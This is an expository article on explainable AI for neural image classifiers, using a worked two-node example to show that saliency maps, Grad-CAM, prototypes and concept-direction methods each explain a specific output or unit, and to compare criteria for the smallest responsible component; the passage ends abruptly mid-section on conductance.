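# Which part of a neural network does an explanation explain? Finding the smallest responsible component in saliency maps, prototype networks and concept methods

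## What an explanation method reads and what it explains

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for describing how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Much of this work concerns neural networks that classify images. Given a network and a photograph, one method produces a heat map over the photograph, another finds training photographs that resemble parts of it, and a third calculates how strongly a concept such as "striped" influences the network's prediction of the class "zebra".

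A saliency map, prototype or concept explanation often describes only part of a network, such as the score of a single class, one neuron in a middle layer, or one direction in a hidden layer's output. Two explanations of different parts can disagree while both are correct. An accurate explanation can also be of little use to a doctor who wants to know why a classifier flagged a scan, if it describes a neuron that had no influence on that decision.

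### A network as a chain of functions

A feedforward neural network is a chain of functions, each applied to the output of the one before. *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, from the online textbook at artint.info, writes the network as f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))). Each function in the chain is a layer, which turns one list of numbers into another. The last is the output layer and the others are hidden layers. A node, or unit, is the part of a layer that outputs a single number. It typically multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

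In a classifier, the output layer usually has one node per class, and the number at that node is the class's logit. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. A class's probability therefore depends on every logit, and it can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit rather than the probability when they generated artificial images to show what a network had learned about a class.

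We can cut the chain at any layer. The layers before the cut form an encoder (or backbone), which turns an image into a list of numbers, its hidden representation. The space of all such lists is the latent space at that layer. The layers after the cut turn the list into logits. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds a bird classifier whose encoder turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position.

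A component is any part of the network that computes a function of its own, such as a node, a layer, a path from input to output, or the whole network. Components overlap. The logit of "sparrow" may involve only one layer as a function of the hidden representation, but as a function of the photograph it involves every layer that feeds it, which is nearly the whole network.

### Saliency maps, prototypes and concept directions

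A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it matters to a chosen output. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by their influence on the logit of one class, using a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They displayed the maps for the highest-scoring class, but the procedure works for any class, so each photograph has a thousand maps, one per class. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, sums up saliency methods with the question "Where does the model look?", which leaves out the choice of class.

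A prototype network compares each input with known cases as part of its own computation. In the design of Chen and colleagues, a prototype is a vector in latent space that equals the encoding of a patch from a training photograph. The network compares each prototype with every patch of a new image and keeps the highest similarity score. For one image of a clay-coloured sparrow, the score was 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of these scores. The network has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species.

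Concept directions start from an idea that a person chooses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. They recorded the activations of one hidden layer for both sets and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Their method, TCAV, reports the share of zebra pictures for which the "zebra" logit rises when the layer's activations shift slightly in that direction.

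### Whole network in, one neuron out

All these methods need a working network, and most software expects the user to supply all of it, but the resulting explanation may concern only a small part. For example, the *Neuron Attribution* documentation for Captum, a software library of interpretability methods, describes a function called NeuronGradient. Its first argument is the model's forward function, which is the complete computation from input to output. The user then names a layer and selects a neuron in it. In the worked example, the model is a ten-class image classifier whose first convolutional layer outputs 12 × 32 × 32 numbers for each image. The example selects one of those 12,288 numbers and computes how it responds to each input value.

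The attribution for a neuron in the first layer has the same shape as the input image and looks like any other saliency map when plotted, but it explains only that neuron's value. The ten class outputs don't affect it, because the gradient of a neuron with respect to the input depends only on the layers up to that neuron. A user who selects a range of neurons gets the attribution for their sum, so the method can also explain a quantity that no single node outputs.

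Another function on the same page, NeuronConductance, takes the same first two arguments, specifies a neuron in the same way, and returns an array in the shape of the input. It additionally requires the index of an output class, because it also uses the gradient of that output with respect to the neuron. Its values describe the flow from the input through the neuron to that class. This difference can't be seen from the format of the two results.

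Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts the library's methods into primary attribution (from input features to the model's output), layer attribution (from the neurons of a layer to the output) and neuron attribution (from input features to one hidden neuron). In practice, people sometimes treat a layer attribution as if it were an attribution to the input. Grad-CAM, a popular way of making heat maps, scores positions in a hidden layer, usually the last convolutional one. According to Captum's documentation, people often enlarge its output to the size of the image and use it as a mask on the input. This replaces positions in the layer with regions of the image, which is reasonable when the layer's grid lines up with the image but is an extra assumption.

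### Target and terms

Philosophers of science call what needs explaining the *explanandum* and what does the explaining the *explanans*. The terms go back at least to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 paper on the logic of explanation. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) brought them to machine learning in *XAI Handbook* because they found researchers using "explanation" for a process, its result and several other things. In their scheme, the explanandum is a fact about the model, such as the value of a parameter or a gradient. The explanation is the process of describing that fact in a way that helps a person understand it, and the explanans is the output of that process. More recent work, such as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses these definitions. In its example, the explanandum is a network's classification of an image, the explanation is Grad-CAM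 and the explanans is the heat map.

The scheme does not separate what a method takes as input from what it explains, a distinction that matters for finding the responsible part. *Unifying VXAI* treats an explanation as a function that maps an explanandum to an explanans, and Palacio and colleagues likewise list a method's inputs as its explanandum. When they compare LIME and SHAP, two methods that fit a simple linear model to a network's predictions on altered copies of an input, they count both the prediction and the input sample as explanandum. This does little harm for those methods. But NeuronGradient takes an entire classifier as input and describes the behaviour of one neuron, so "explanandum" cannot refer to both.

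It therefore helps to distinguish what a method *reads* from its *target*, the component whose behaviour the result describes. The target is the explanandum in the strict sense. The result is expressed in *terms*, such as pixels, training patches or concepts, which correspond to the explanans. (Palacio and colleagues use "target domain" for a method's output side, which here belongs to the terms.) These three differ as follows for the methods so far and for one more, which describes neurons in words.

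| Method | What it reads | Target | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class saliency map | the network's gradients for one image | one class's logit | pixels |
| NeuronGradient | the same, with a neuron selected | one hidden neuron | pixels |
| Similarity map of a prototype | the encoder's output and the prototype | one prototype's similarity score | image regions and a training patch |
| TCAV | activations and gradients at one layer | one class's logit, across images of that class | a concept direction |
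| LIME | inputs and predictions only | the prediction near one input | weights on input features |
| Linear explanation of a neuron | the neuron's activations | one neuron, across all inputs | human concepts |

The last row comes from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". Many earlier methods used only the inputs that activate a neuron most, but the paper finds that a neuron's effect on the network's outputs is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. An explanation that fits a neuron at its highest activations can therefore fail for the neuron as a whole.

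Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, blame much of the confusion in the field on unclear explananda, the things to be explained. They argue that disputes over how to sample inputs are often hidden disputes over what the explanation is supposed to explain. Their possible explananda include the model's prediction, the real quantity that the model tries to predict, and "an intermediate model element". They also list intermediate elements, with the inputs and the dataset, among the explanantia, the things that do the explaining. Both listings are correct, because a hidden neuron is the explanandum when we ask what in the image makes it fire, and part of the explanans when we ask how much it adds to the logit of "sparrow". In Captum's terms, the first question calls for neuron attribution and the second for layer attribution.

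The usual classifications of XAI methods do little to identify what a method explains. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) classifies methods by whether the explanation is part of the model's own computation or produced afterwards, whether the method uses the model's internals or only its inputs and outputs, and whether it covers one case or many. The second axis records what a method reads, but none records what it explains, so they don't distinguish a class saliency map from a NeuronGradient map. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) does better by separating the focus of an explanation from the access the method needs, and it warns that explaining the wrong aspect of a model's behaviour can mislead the audience. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) goes furthest and sorts methods by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations.

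Some methods are hard to classify even with the right categories. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) distinguishes explanations of a whole model from explanations of single neurons, and puts Network Dissection under the whole model. But Network Dissection measures how well hidden units line up with human concepts, and only the summary of those measurements describes the whole model.

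### A network with two hidden nodes

A network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and two classes, A and B, gives an example of the problem that is small enough to work through by hand. The input is x1 = 2, x2 = 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden node h1 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 |
| Hidden node h2 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 3 |
| Logit of A | 2h1 + h2 | 5 |
| Logit of B | −h1 + h2 | 2 |
| Margin | A − B | 3 |

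The encoder consists of the two hidden nodes and maps the input to the point (1, 3) in latent space. The softmax gives A a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²), about 0.953. With two classes, this probability depends only on the margin, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B.

If someone passes this network to a method like NeuronGradient and selects h1, the method reads everything in the table, but its result describes how h1 responds to x1 and x2. Changing the logit of A from 2h1 + h2 to 20h1 + h2 raises the logit from 5 to 23 and the margin from 3 to 21. The explanation of h1 does not change, but the conductance of h1 for class A grows tenfold.

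With the original weights back in place, the network's answer is A. The margin behind that answer is

(2h1 + h2) − (−h1 + h2) = 3h1.

The second hidden node, h2, cancels out of the formula for every input. If h2 were 30 instead of 3, the logits would be 32 and 29, and the probability of A would still be 0.953. The formula also shows that B can never be more probable than A, because h1 is never negative. When x1 is no larger than x2, h1 is zero and the two classes are equally probable.

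Which part is responsible for the answer "A" depends on the target being explained and on what "responsible" means, for which there are competing definitions. If the target is the logit of A, both hidden nodes are responsible, with h2 supplying 3 of its 5 points and h1 supplying 2. If the target is the margin, h1 alone is responsible. One could also object that h1 by itself outputs the number 1 and not a class, so the responsible part must include at least the weights that connect h1 to the two logits. All three answers are consistent with the same forward pass.

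## Three ways to define the smallest responsible component

Three parts of the small network could be responsible for the answer "A": both hidden nodes, h1 alone, or h1 with the weights that carry its value to the logits. The choice depends on how we define "responsible", and three definitions are reasonable. By *dependence*, the responsible component is the smallest part of the network that must stay fixed for the explanation to stay the same. By *description*, it is the smallest part whose behaviour the explanation describes. By *cause*, it is the smallest part that would alter the output if changed.

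These are working definitions. The phrase "function component" does not appear to have been used in this sense in earlier published work. The nearest established term is "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have an independent meaning. Each unit in that paper outputs a single number, which excludes layers and other larger parts.

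### One explanation, three components

Suppose a layer attribution assigns 2 points of A's logit to h1 and 3 to h2. To apply the dependence criterion, we look for weights that we could change without changing those two numbers. Each contribution is the unit's value times its weight in the logit, and that value depends on two weights on the inputs. Changing any one of these six weights changes a contribution, while the two weights into B can take any value. We have to change one weight at a time because several changes can cancel, for example if we double the weights into h1 and halve the weight from h1 to A. Randomisation tests apply this criterion by replacing trained weights with random ones.

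The component is smaller when we define it by description. The claim covers only how node A adds up its inputs, which involves two weights. It doesn't cover why h1 is 1 or why h2 is 3.

Under the causal definition, the smallest responsible component depends on the output. The simplest test is ablation, which here means setting a node's value to zero and recalculating everything after it.

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin |
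|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| h1 set to 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| h2 set to 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The ablation results match the formulas. h2 matters more than h1 for the logit of A, but only h1 matters for the margin, so the ranking of the two nodes reverses between these outputs. For the margin, the component by cause is h1, which shares no weights with the component by description.

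*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) found that the most influential units in a trained network also changed with the output. It measured how strongly units in a middle layer of VGG16, an image classifier, influenced the network's output for a photograph of a sports car. For the "sports car" score, the two most influential units responded to the wheel and the side of the car. For the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential unit responded to the hard top. The scores are softmax outputs, so this is a difference of probabilities, not logits. The result makes sense because convertibles also have wheels, but it relies on looking at example images.

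Description and cause can also differ for a single neuron. Freiesleben and König point out that a neuron in a bird classifier may "represent" wings, in that it fires when wings are present, but removing it may change the predictions only slightly or not at all. In that case, "this neuron detects wings" describes the neuron, but the neuron isn't responsible for the classification.

Leino and colleagues tested how well a unit's activation indicates its importance. They kept a selection of the 4,096 units in one layer of VGG16, set the rest to zero, and checked how well the network still recognised a given class. They could match the original network's performance with as few as 1% of the units when they chose them by influence, but needed at least half when they chose the most active ones.

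Some of their selections did better than the whole network. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw pictures, while the best selection by influence recognised 71% and the best by activation 21%. This is useful for building a chainsaw detector, but a part that recognises chainsaws where the whole network fails can't explain the network's answers on those pictures, because it behaves differently from the network.

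### Changed to what?

The cause criterion must also specify what the component's value changes to. Zero is the usual choice, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) repeats a common criticism that the network may never have produced that value in training. The small network has the same problem if its inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness. h2 is then never smaller than h1, so no input could produce the state that the second ablation created, with h1 at 1 and h2 at 0.

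Activation patching takes the replacement value from another input instead. It runs the network once on the original input, once on a "corrupt" input, and a third time on one of the two with a component's value taken from the other run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the direction of the swap matters. The component is necessary if performance drops when we put its corrupt value into the original run, and sufficient if performance recovers when we put its original value into the corrupt run.

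Let the corrupt input be x1 = 1, x2 = 1, which gives h1 = 0, h2 = 2 and a logit of 2 for both classes. Putting the corrupt value of h1 into the original run lowers the margin from 3 to 0. Putting the original value of h1 into the corrupt run raises it from 0 to 3. So h1 is both necessary and sufficient for the margin with this pair of inputs, and h2 is neither.

Patching h1 now lowers the logit of A from 5 to 3, while patching h2 lowers it only to 4. So h1 matters more, whereas h2 mattered more when the replacement was zero. The network is the same, and only the replacement value has changed.

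*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about language models, where researchers look for *circuits*, subsets of a network's nodes and connections that produce a particular behaviour. It argues that the choice of ablation method partly defines which circuit is optimal, and it doesn't prescribe a single correct method.

Leino and colleagues draw a related distinction between attribution, which is how much of an output we can credit to a neuron, and influence, which is how sensitive the output is to that neuron. For the logit of A, h2 has an attribution of 3 but an influence of 1, because the logit rises by one point for each point of h2. For h1, both numbers are 2, so h1 ranks first by influence and h2 ranks first by attribution. For the margin, all of these methods select h1 alone, so that conclusion is much safer than any ranking for the logit.

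### A node's own rule and everything upstream

The logit of A, like that of "sparrow", is a different function depending on whether we start from the hidden nodes or the network's inputs. The first function is the node's local rule, 2h1 + h2, which has two weights. The second also includes everything upstream, so it is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) and has six weights. The other two of the network's eight weights belong to B. The two functions are the same for h1 because it receives the network's inputs directly.

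Oikarinen and colleagues use the upstream reading. They hold that an explanation of a neuron should approximate the function from the network's input to the neuron's activation. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on what "mechanistic" means in interpretability research, fits the local reading better. It defines a causal mechanism as a function from some of a model's variables to others. These variables can be hidden values, so 2h1 + h2 counts as a mechanism by itself.

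Both readings are valid, but they suit different claims. "This neuron responds to dogs" is about the upstream function, because dogs appear in photographs, not in a hidden layer's output. "This node counts h1 twice" is about the local rule.

Changing the encoder shows the difference. Suppose we swap the weights into h1 with the weights into h2, so that h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 1. The local rule of A is still 2h1 + h2, so any correct description of it remains correct. But near our example, the logit as a function of the inputs has changed from 3x1 − x2 to 3x1 + x2. A gradient-based saliency map that showed that raising x2 lowers the logit now shows that raising x2 increases it.

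We can also rewrite a network without changing what it computes, for example by replacing h2 with two nodes that each output half of its value. Leino and colleagues' axiom of slice invariance requires a neuron to have the same influence however we divide the network around it, as long as the neuron computes the same function of the input and the output responds to it in the same way. This is a useful correction to the dependence criterion, because the influence of h1 on the logit of A depends on how h1 responds to the input and how the logit responds to h1, and different sets of weights can implement the same two functions.

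### What "smallest" counts

Splitting h2 in two also adds a node to the network, so the number of nodes depends partly on how someone wrote the network down. We can also count weights. Leaving out the inputs, the candidates in the original version compare as follows.

| Component | Nodes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit of A, local rule | 1 | 2 |
| All paths from the inputs through h1 to the two logits | 3 | 4 |
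| Logit of A with everything upstream | 3 | 6 |
| Whole network | 4 | 8 |

The paths through h1 are included to answer the objection that h1 outputs a number, not a class. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), on whether a network's behaviour has a single mechanistic explanation, requires a circuit to contain at least one path from input nodes to output nodes. By that rule h1 alone isn't a circuit, but the paths through it are, and their four weights reproduce the margin for every input. Without some rule of this kind, the output node would trivially meet the cause criterion, because changing it always changes the output.

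Counting connections instead of nodes can change the result. If we cut only the connection from h2 to A, the logit of A falls from 5 to 2 while B stays at 2, so the margin falls to 0. Setting h2 to zero leaves the margin at 3 because it removes both of h2's connections. A researcher who tests connections one at a time would therefore conclude that those from h2 are indispensable, while one who tests whole nodes would discard h2.

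Hadad and colleagues define four levels of minimality. They start from a test of whether a part of the network is faithful, meaning it still behaves like the whole. Their example has two binary inputs, p and q, and six nodes: v1 = q, v2 and v3 both equal p, v4 and v5 both equal "p or q but not both", and v6 is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of the nodes are 1. The pairs cancel, so the output always equals q.

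| Level | Requirement for a faithful part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular element breaks it | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single element breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of elements breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful part has fewer elements | v1 |

In the locally minimal example, v2 and v3 each look essential, but we can remove both together. The same is true of the two connections from h2. This matters in practice because many search methods remove one element at a time. Even if such a search repeats until no single removal works, it guarantees only local minimality, and the number of tests it needs can grow with the square of the number of elements. From here on, "minimal" means subset-minimal. A minimal part isn't always the smallest, since v2 and v4 together do what v1 does alone. Two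 different parts can also both be minimal.

All four levels also depend on what counts as an element. Hadad and colleagues leave this to the user, who may choose neurons, convolution filters or larger blocks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the units that researchers intervene on, describes the main trade-off, which is that finer units are more precise but there are more of them to search through.

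According to the same survey, many meaningful features correspond to subspaces of a layer that don't line up with individual neurons, which is a reason to count dimensions rather than nodes. The logit of A depends on both hidden nodes, but only through the sum 2h1 + h2, which is a single direction in latent space. Its hidden part therefore has size two if we count nodes and size one if we count dimensions. But any logit that is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer depends on one direction in that layer, whether the layer has two nodes or 4,096, so the dimension count there is always one and can't be used to distinguish a simple class from a complicated one.

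### Published ways to state a target

*Unifying VXAI* describes the thing to be explained as "usually a model or a model's decision". This description is too coarse to distinguish the logit of A from the margin or from h1. Some other proposals are more precise.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, build explanations out of *annotations*. An annotation consists of a subgraph with named entry and exit nodes, a hypothesis about what the subgraph does, and evidence for it. For h1, the entry nodes are x1 and x2, the exit node is h1, the hypothesis is "outputs the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or zero if it doesn't", and the evidence is the formula. Ablation can also serve as evidence. A further annotation has to explain how the parts combine, for example "h2 adds the same amount to both logits, so the margin is three times h1". By this standard, a saliency map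 isn't yet an explanation because it contains no hypothesis, though it can support one.

This format fixes where the component begins and ends, and it requires someone to write the claim down. It suits models with few parts. Merry and colleagues apply it to a cardiovascular risk model in clinical use in New Zealand, writing 12 annotations for its predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. They are pessimistic about dense networks, in which every node connects to every node in the next layer. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 nodes and one output has 336 connections and about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, and nothing in its wiring shows where to draw a boundary.

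The two-node network is dense in the same sense, but h1 still separates cleanly from the rest for the margin because of the values of the weights. This doesn't contradict Merry and colleagues, who present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary for explainability. It does mean that wiring alone is a poor guide to where a component's boundary lies. Their definition also doesn't require the subgraph to be the smallest one that fits the hypothesis, so it needs a separate rule for minimality.

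Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of interpretability for language models, identify a target by two states of the system and define a mechanism as a process that relates them. The states of the third layer and the fourth layer, for example, pick out the fourth layer. They sort mechanisms into four types:

- Input-output mechanisms run from the raw input to the final output, as in a class saliency map.
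- Input-internal mechanisms run from the input to a hidden representation, as in an explanation of how h1 responds to x1 and x2.
- Internal-internal mechanisms concern the working of components inside the network, such as neurons and circuits.
- Concept-output mechanisms also end at the output but begin with a concept that the input conveys, such as the tone of a text.

The four types are easy to apply. When Calderon and Reichart had a language model sort papers by mechanism, its labels matched those of human experts 93% of the time. But the types are coarser than the definition. The step from (h1, h2) to the logit of A fits the definition but none of the types exactly, because it starts inside the network and ends at the output. The "input-output" type also does not distinguish the logit from the margin. In their survey, Calderon and Reichart found that people outside language processing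 rarely use explanations of internal components. Such readers may well assume that any explanation describes the whole system, so an explanation of a single neuron should be labelled as such.

Freiesleben and König hold that the purpose of an explanation determines what it has to explain. Their example is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Such an explanation should leave out age if the reader wants a better decision next time, since nobody can become younger, but age may be the most important entry if the reader wants to contest the decision as discriminatory. They add that the explaining factor should usually make a difference to what it explains, which favours the cause criterion. The purpose can determine which output matters, but not how to find the component responsible for it.

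Leino and colleagues come closest to a complete specification. Their method takes a place to cut the network, a "quantity of interest" (such as one class score or the difference between two), and a "distribution of interest" (the set of inputs the explanation covers). It measures only influence, so users who want to know about dependence or the effect of ablation need another method.

### How to state which component is responsible

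These proposals combine into a four-step procedure. The order follows *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which found that researchers commonly specify a behaviour, by choosing a metric and a data set, before testing any components.

1. Name the output. It can be a logit, a margin, a probability or the value of a hidden node. "The prediction" is not specific enough, since h2 is the more important node for the logit of A under zero ablation and irrelevant to the margin.

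2. Name the entry and exit points. This separates a node's local rule from its upstream function, and it excludes the trivial answer that the output node is responsible for itself. It also helps to say whether the elements between those points are nodes, weights or directions.

3. Name the inputs covered. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, then h1 is already zero, and setting it to zero changes nothing. Descriptions depend on the inputs too. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. On the pictures that make it fire, "animal" fits as well as "pet". On all six, "animal" is wrong half the time.

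4. Name the criterion. For dependence, state which result must stay the same, and for description, write out the claim. For cause, give the replacement value and say whether the test is for necessity or sufficiency.

One complete statement about the small network is "For all inputs where x1 is greater than x2, h1 is the smallest component among the hidden nodes that is necessary for the margin between A and B, with zero as the replacement value." Another is "At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the contributions of h1 and h2 to the logit of A depend on the six weights between the inputs and that logit." A reader can confirm both with a few lines of arithmetic.

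## Which output, unit or layer a saliency map is about

A saliency map does not show which of the network's numbers its scores explain. The user, or a default setting in the software, chose that number before the calculation. In the small network with inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, six reasonable choices can produce only three different maps.

### Calculating a gradient map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map, the kind Simonyan and colleagues displayed. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input value. Each slope measures how fast a chosen number changes when that input value rises slightly. The calculation for the logit of A has five steps.

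1. Run the network on the input and record the value of every node.
2. Put a starting value on each output node, here 1 on A and 0 on B.
3. Move back one layer. Each hidden node receives the starting values of the nodes it feeds, multiplied by the connecting weights. h1 receives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, and h2 receives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.
4. Multiply by the slope of the non-linear function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the node is above zero and 0 when it isn't. Both nodes are above zero, so the values stay at 2 and 1.
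5. Repeat until the input. x1 receives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and x2 receives 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1.

The gradient is (3, −1), so raising x1 by 0.1 raises the logit of A by 0.3, and raising x2 by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1.

The values that start the backward pass determine what the saliency map explains. If we start with 1 on A and −1 on B, h1 receives 3, h2 receives 0, and the result is (3, −3), the gradient of the margin between A and B. To explain h1, we start at h1 and ignore everything after it.

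The target has to be a single number, or scalar. Two logits together have a table of slopes with a row for each, (3, −1) for A and (0, 2) for B. A map with one score per input value has to use one row or combine them. Starting backpropagation with 1 on both outputs adds the rows to give (3, 1), the gradient of the sum of the logits, which is rarely of interest.

| Target | Value | Gradient | Sign removed, largest entry scaled to 1 |
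|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 5 | (3, −1) | (1, 0.33) |
| Logit of B | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Margin | 3 | (3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Probability of A | 0.953 | (0.136, −0.136) | (1, 1) |
| h1 | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| h2 | 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The last column matters because many displays remove the sign and rescale the scores. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, used the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels. After both steps, four of the six targets produce the same picture. Even with the signs kept, the maps for the margin, the probability of A and h1 differ only in scale.

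### Why a probability involves every logit

The probability in the fourth row needs one more step, because the softmax comes after the logits. Write yₜ for the logit of the class we want to explain and pₜ for its probability:

pₜ = exp(yₜ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

The sum runs over all classes. Raising yₜ increases both the numerator and the denominator, while raising the logit of another class s increases only the denominator. The slopes are

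∂pₜ/∂yₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) and ∂pₜ/∂yₛ = −pₜpₛ.

These are the starting values for the calculation above. If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, the result is

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × (∇yₜ − Σ cₛ∇yₛ), where cₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ).

This sum runs over every class except t. The weights cₛ add up to 1, and more likely competitors get larger weights. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient of the first probability is 0.24 times the difference between the first logit's gradient and a weighted sum of the other two, with weights of 0.75 for the second and 0.25 for the third. With only two classes, the competitor's weight is 1 and the bracket is the gradient of the margin. In the small network this gives 0.953 × 0.047 × (3, −3), or about (0.136, −0.136).

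The gradient of A's logit does not depend on the weights into B, because the backward pass starts with zero at B. Suppose we change B's logit from −h1 + h2 to 50h1 − 7h2. It rises from 2 to 29, and the network now predicts B with near certainty, but the gradient map for A's logit is still (3, −1).

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) argues that researchers often confuse explaining a logit with explaining a probability, and attributes part of the confusion to software. Classifiers written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually end at the logits, so a tool that explains the model's output explains a logit even when the method's inventors meant a probability. If a softmax is added to the end of the model, the same call to the tool explains a probability instead.

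### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A slope measures how a small change in an input would affect the output, but not how much of the present output comes from that input. A common remedy is to multiply each slope by the input value, which gives (6, −1) for the logit of A and (6, −3) for the margin. The entries add up to 5 and 3, the values of the two targets. The sums match exactly because this network has no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles both logits. Most networks do have constant terms, so the sum can differ from the target's value.

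Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, makes the sum exact in general. It needs a second input for comparison, called the baseline, which for photographs is often a black image. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, restate the formula. For a target F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input value i is

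IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + r(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dr.

As r goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x. For each input value, integrated gradients averages the slope of the output F along this line and multiplies it by the total change in that value. The method uses gradients at many artificial inputs, which for a black baseline are darkened copies of the photograph. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

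Both hidden nodes are active all along the line from a baseline of zero, and the slopes of the logits are constant. The scores for the logit of A are again (6, −1). For the probability they are about (0.905, −0.453), which add up to the rise from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.953. The score of x2 is a sixth the size of x1's for the logit and half the size for the probability, so including the softmax makes a visible difference.

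Integration also solves a problem called saturation. With the inputs raised to 20 and 10, the margin is 30 and the probability of A is so close to 1 that it can hardly rise. Its gradient is therefore only about 3 × 10⁻¹³ in magnitude for each input. Integrated gradients still gives about (1, −0.5), because it also covers the part of the line where the probability was rising.

We also have to choose a baseline, just as we choose a replacement value in ablation. If we use (1, 1) from the patching example as the baseline, it differs from the input we are explaining only in x1, so x2 gets a score of zero. The scores are then (3, 0) for both the logit of A and the margin, so a poorly chosen baseline can hide the difference between two targets.

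### Grad-CAM and the choice of a layer

Grad-CAM has a scalar target too, but it scores positions in a hidden layer instead of pixels. A convolutional layer outputs several channels, each of which is a grid of numbers from one filter, or feature detector, applied at every position. Write aₖ(i, j) for the value of channel k at row i and column j, and Z for the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight,

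wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂yₜ/∂aₖ(i, j),

which is the average slope of the target logit with respect to that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position:

M(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖaₖ(i, j)).

The final ReLU removes positions that count against the class. Wang and Wang leave it out because they want to see those positions.

Grad-CAM uses the activations of one layer and the gradient of the target with respect to them. The weights before that layer affect the map only through the activations they produce. If two encoders give the same activations for a photograph and the later layers are the same, the Grad-CAM maps are identical, although the gradient maps over the pixels may differ. Choosing another layer keeps the class logit as the target but changes the grid and the features used to explain it.

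Averaging the slopes can remove a channel from the map. If the channel raises the logit at one position and lowers it by the same amount at another, its average slope is zero. Wang and Wang also test a variant called linear approximation, which keeps both effects by multiplying each activation by its own slope.

The last step enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. For an encoder like that of Chen and colleagues, this stretches 49 scores over 50,176 pixels, so each score appears to belong to the 32 by 32 pixel square it covers. This is a fair approximation in a convolutional network, because each filter takes its input from a small neighbourhood and the grid keeps the layout of the image. But successive layers widen the area that each position depends on, so near the end of the network that area is usually much larger than the square.

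The assumption that each position in a layer corresponds to the same position in the image is weaker for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, applied Grad-CAM to such a network by treating the outputs of a late layer as if they were still arranged on the image grid. They warn that some layers have little or no spatial coherence. A bright square over a bird's head shows that the information at that position in the layer mattered to the class, but that information may have come from the background.

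### Maps of internal parts and maps through them

Conductance follows only the influence that passes through a hidden node on its way to an output, whereas NeuronGradient stops at the node. Dhamdhere and colleagues take the formula for integrated gradients and keep only the part of the slope that runs through a hidden neuron h:

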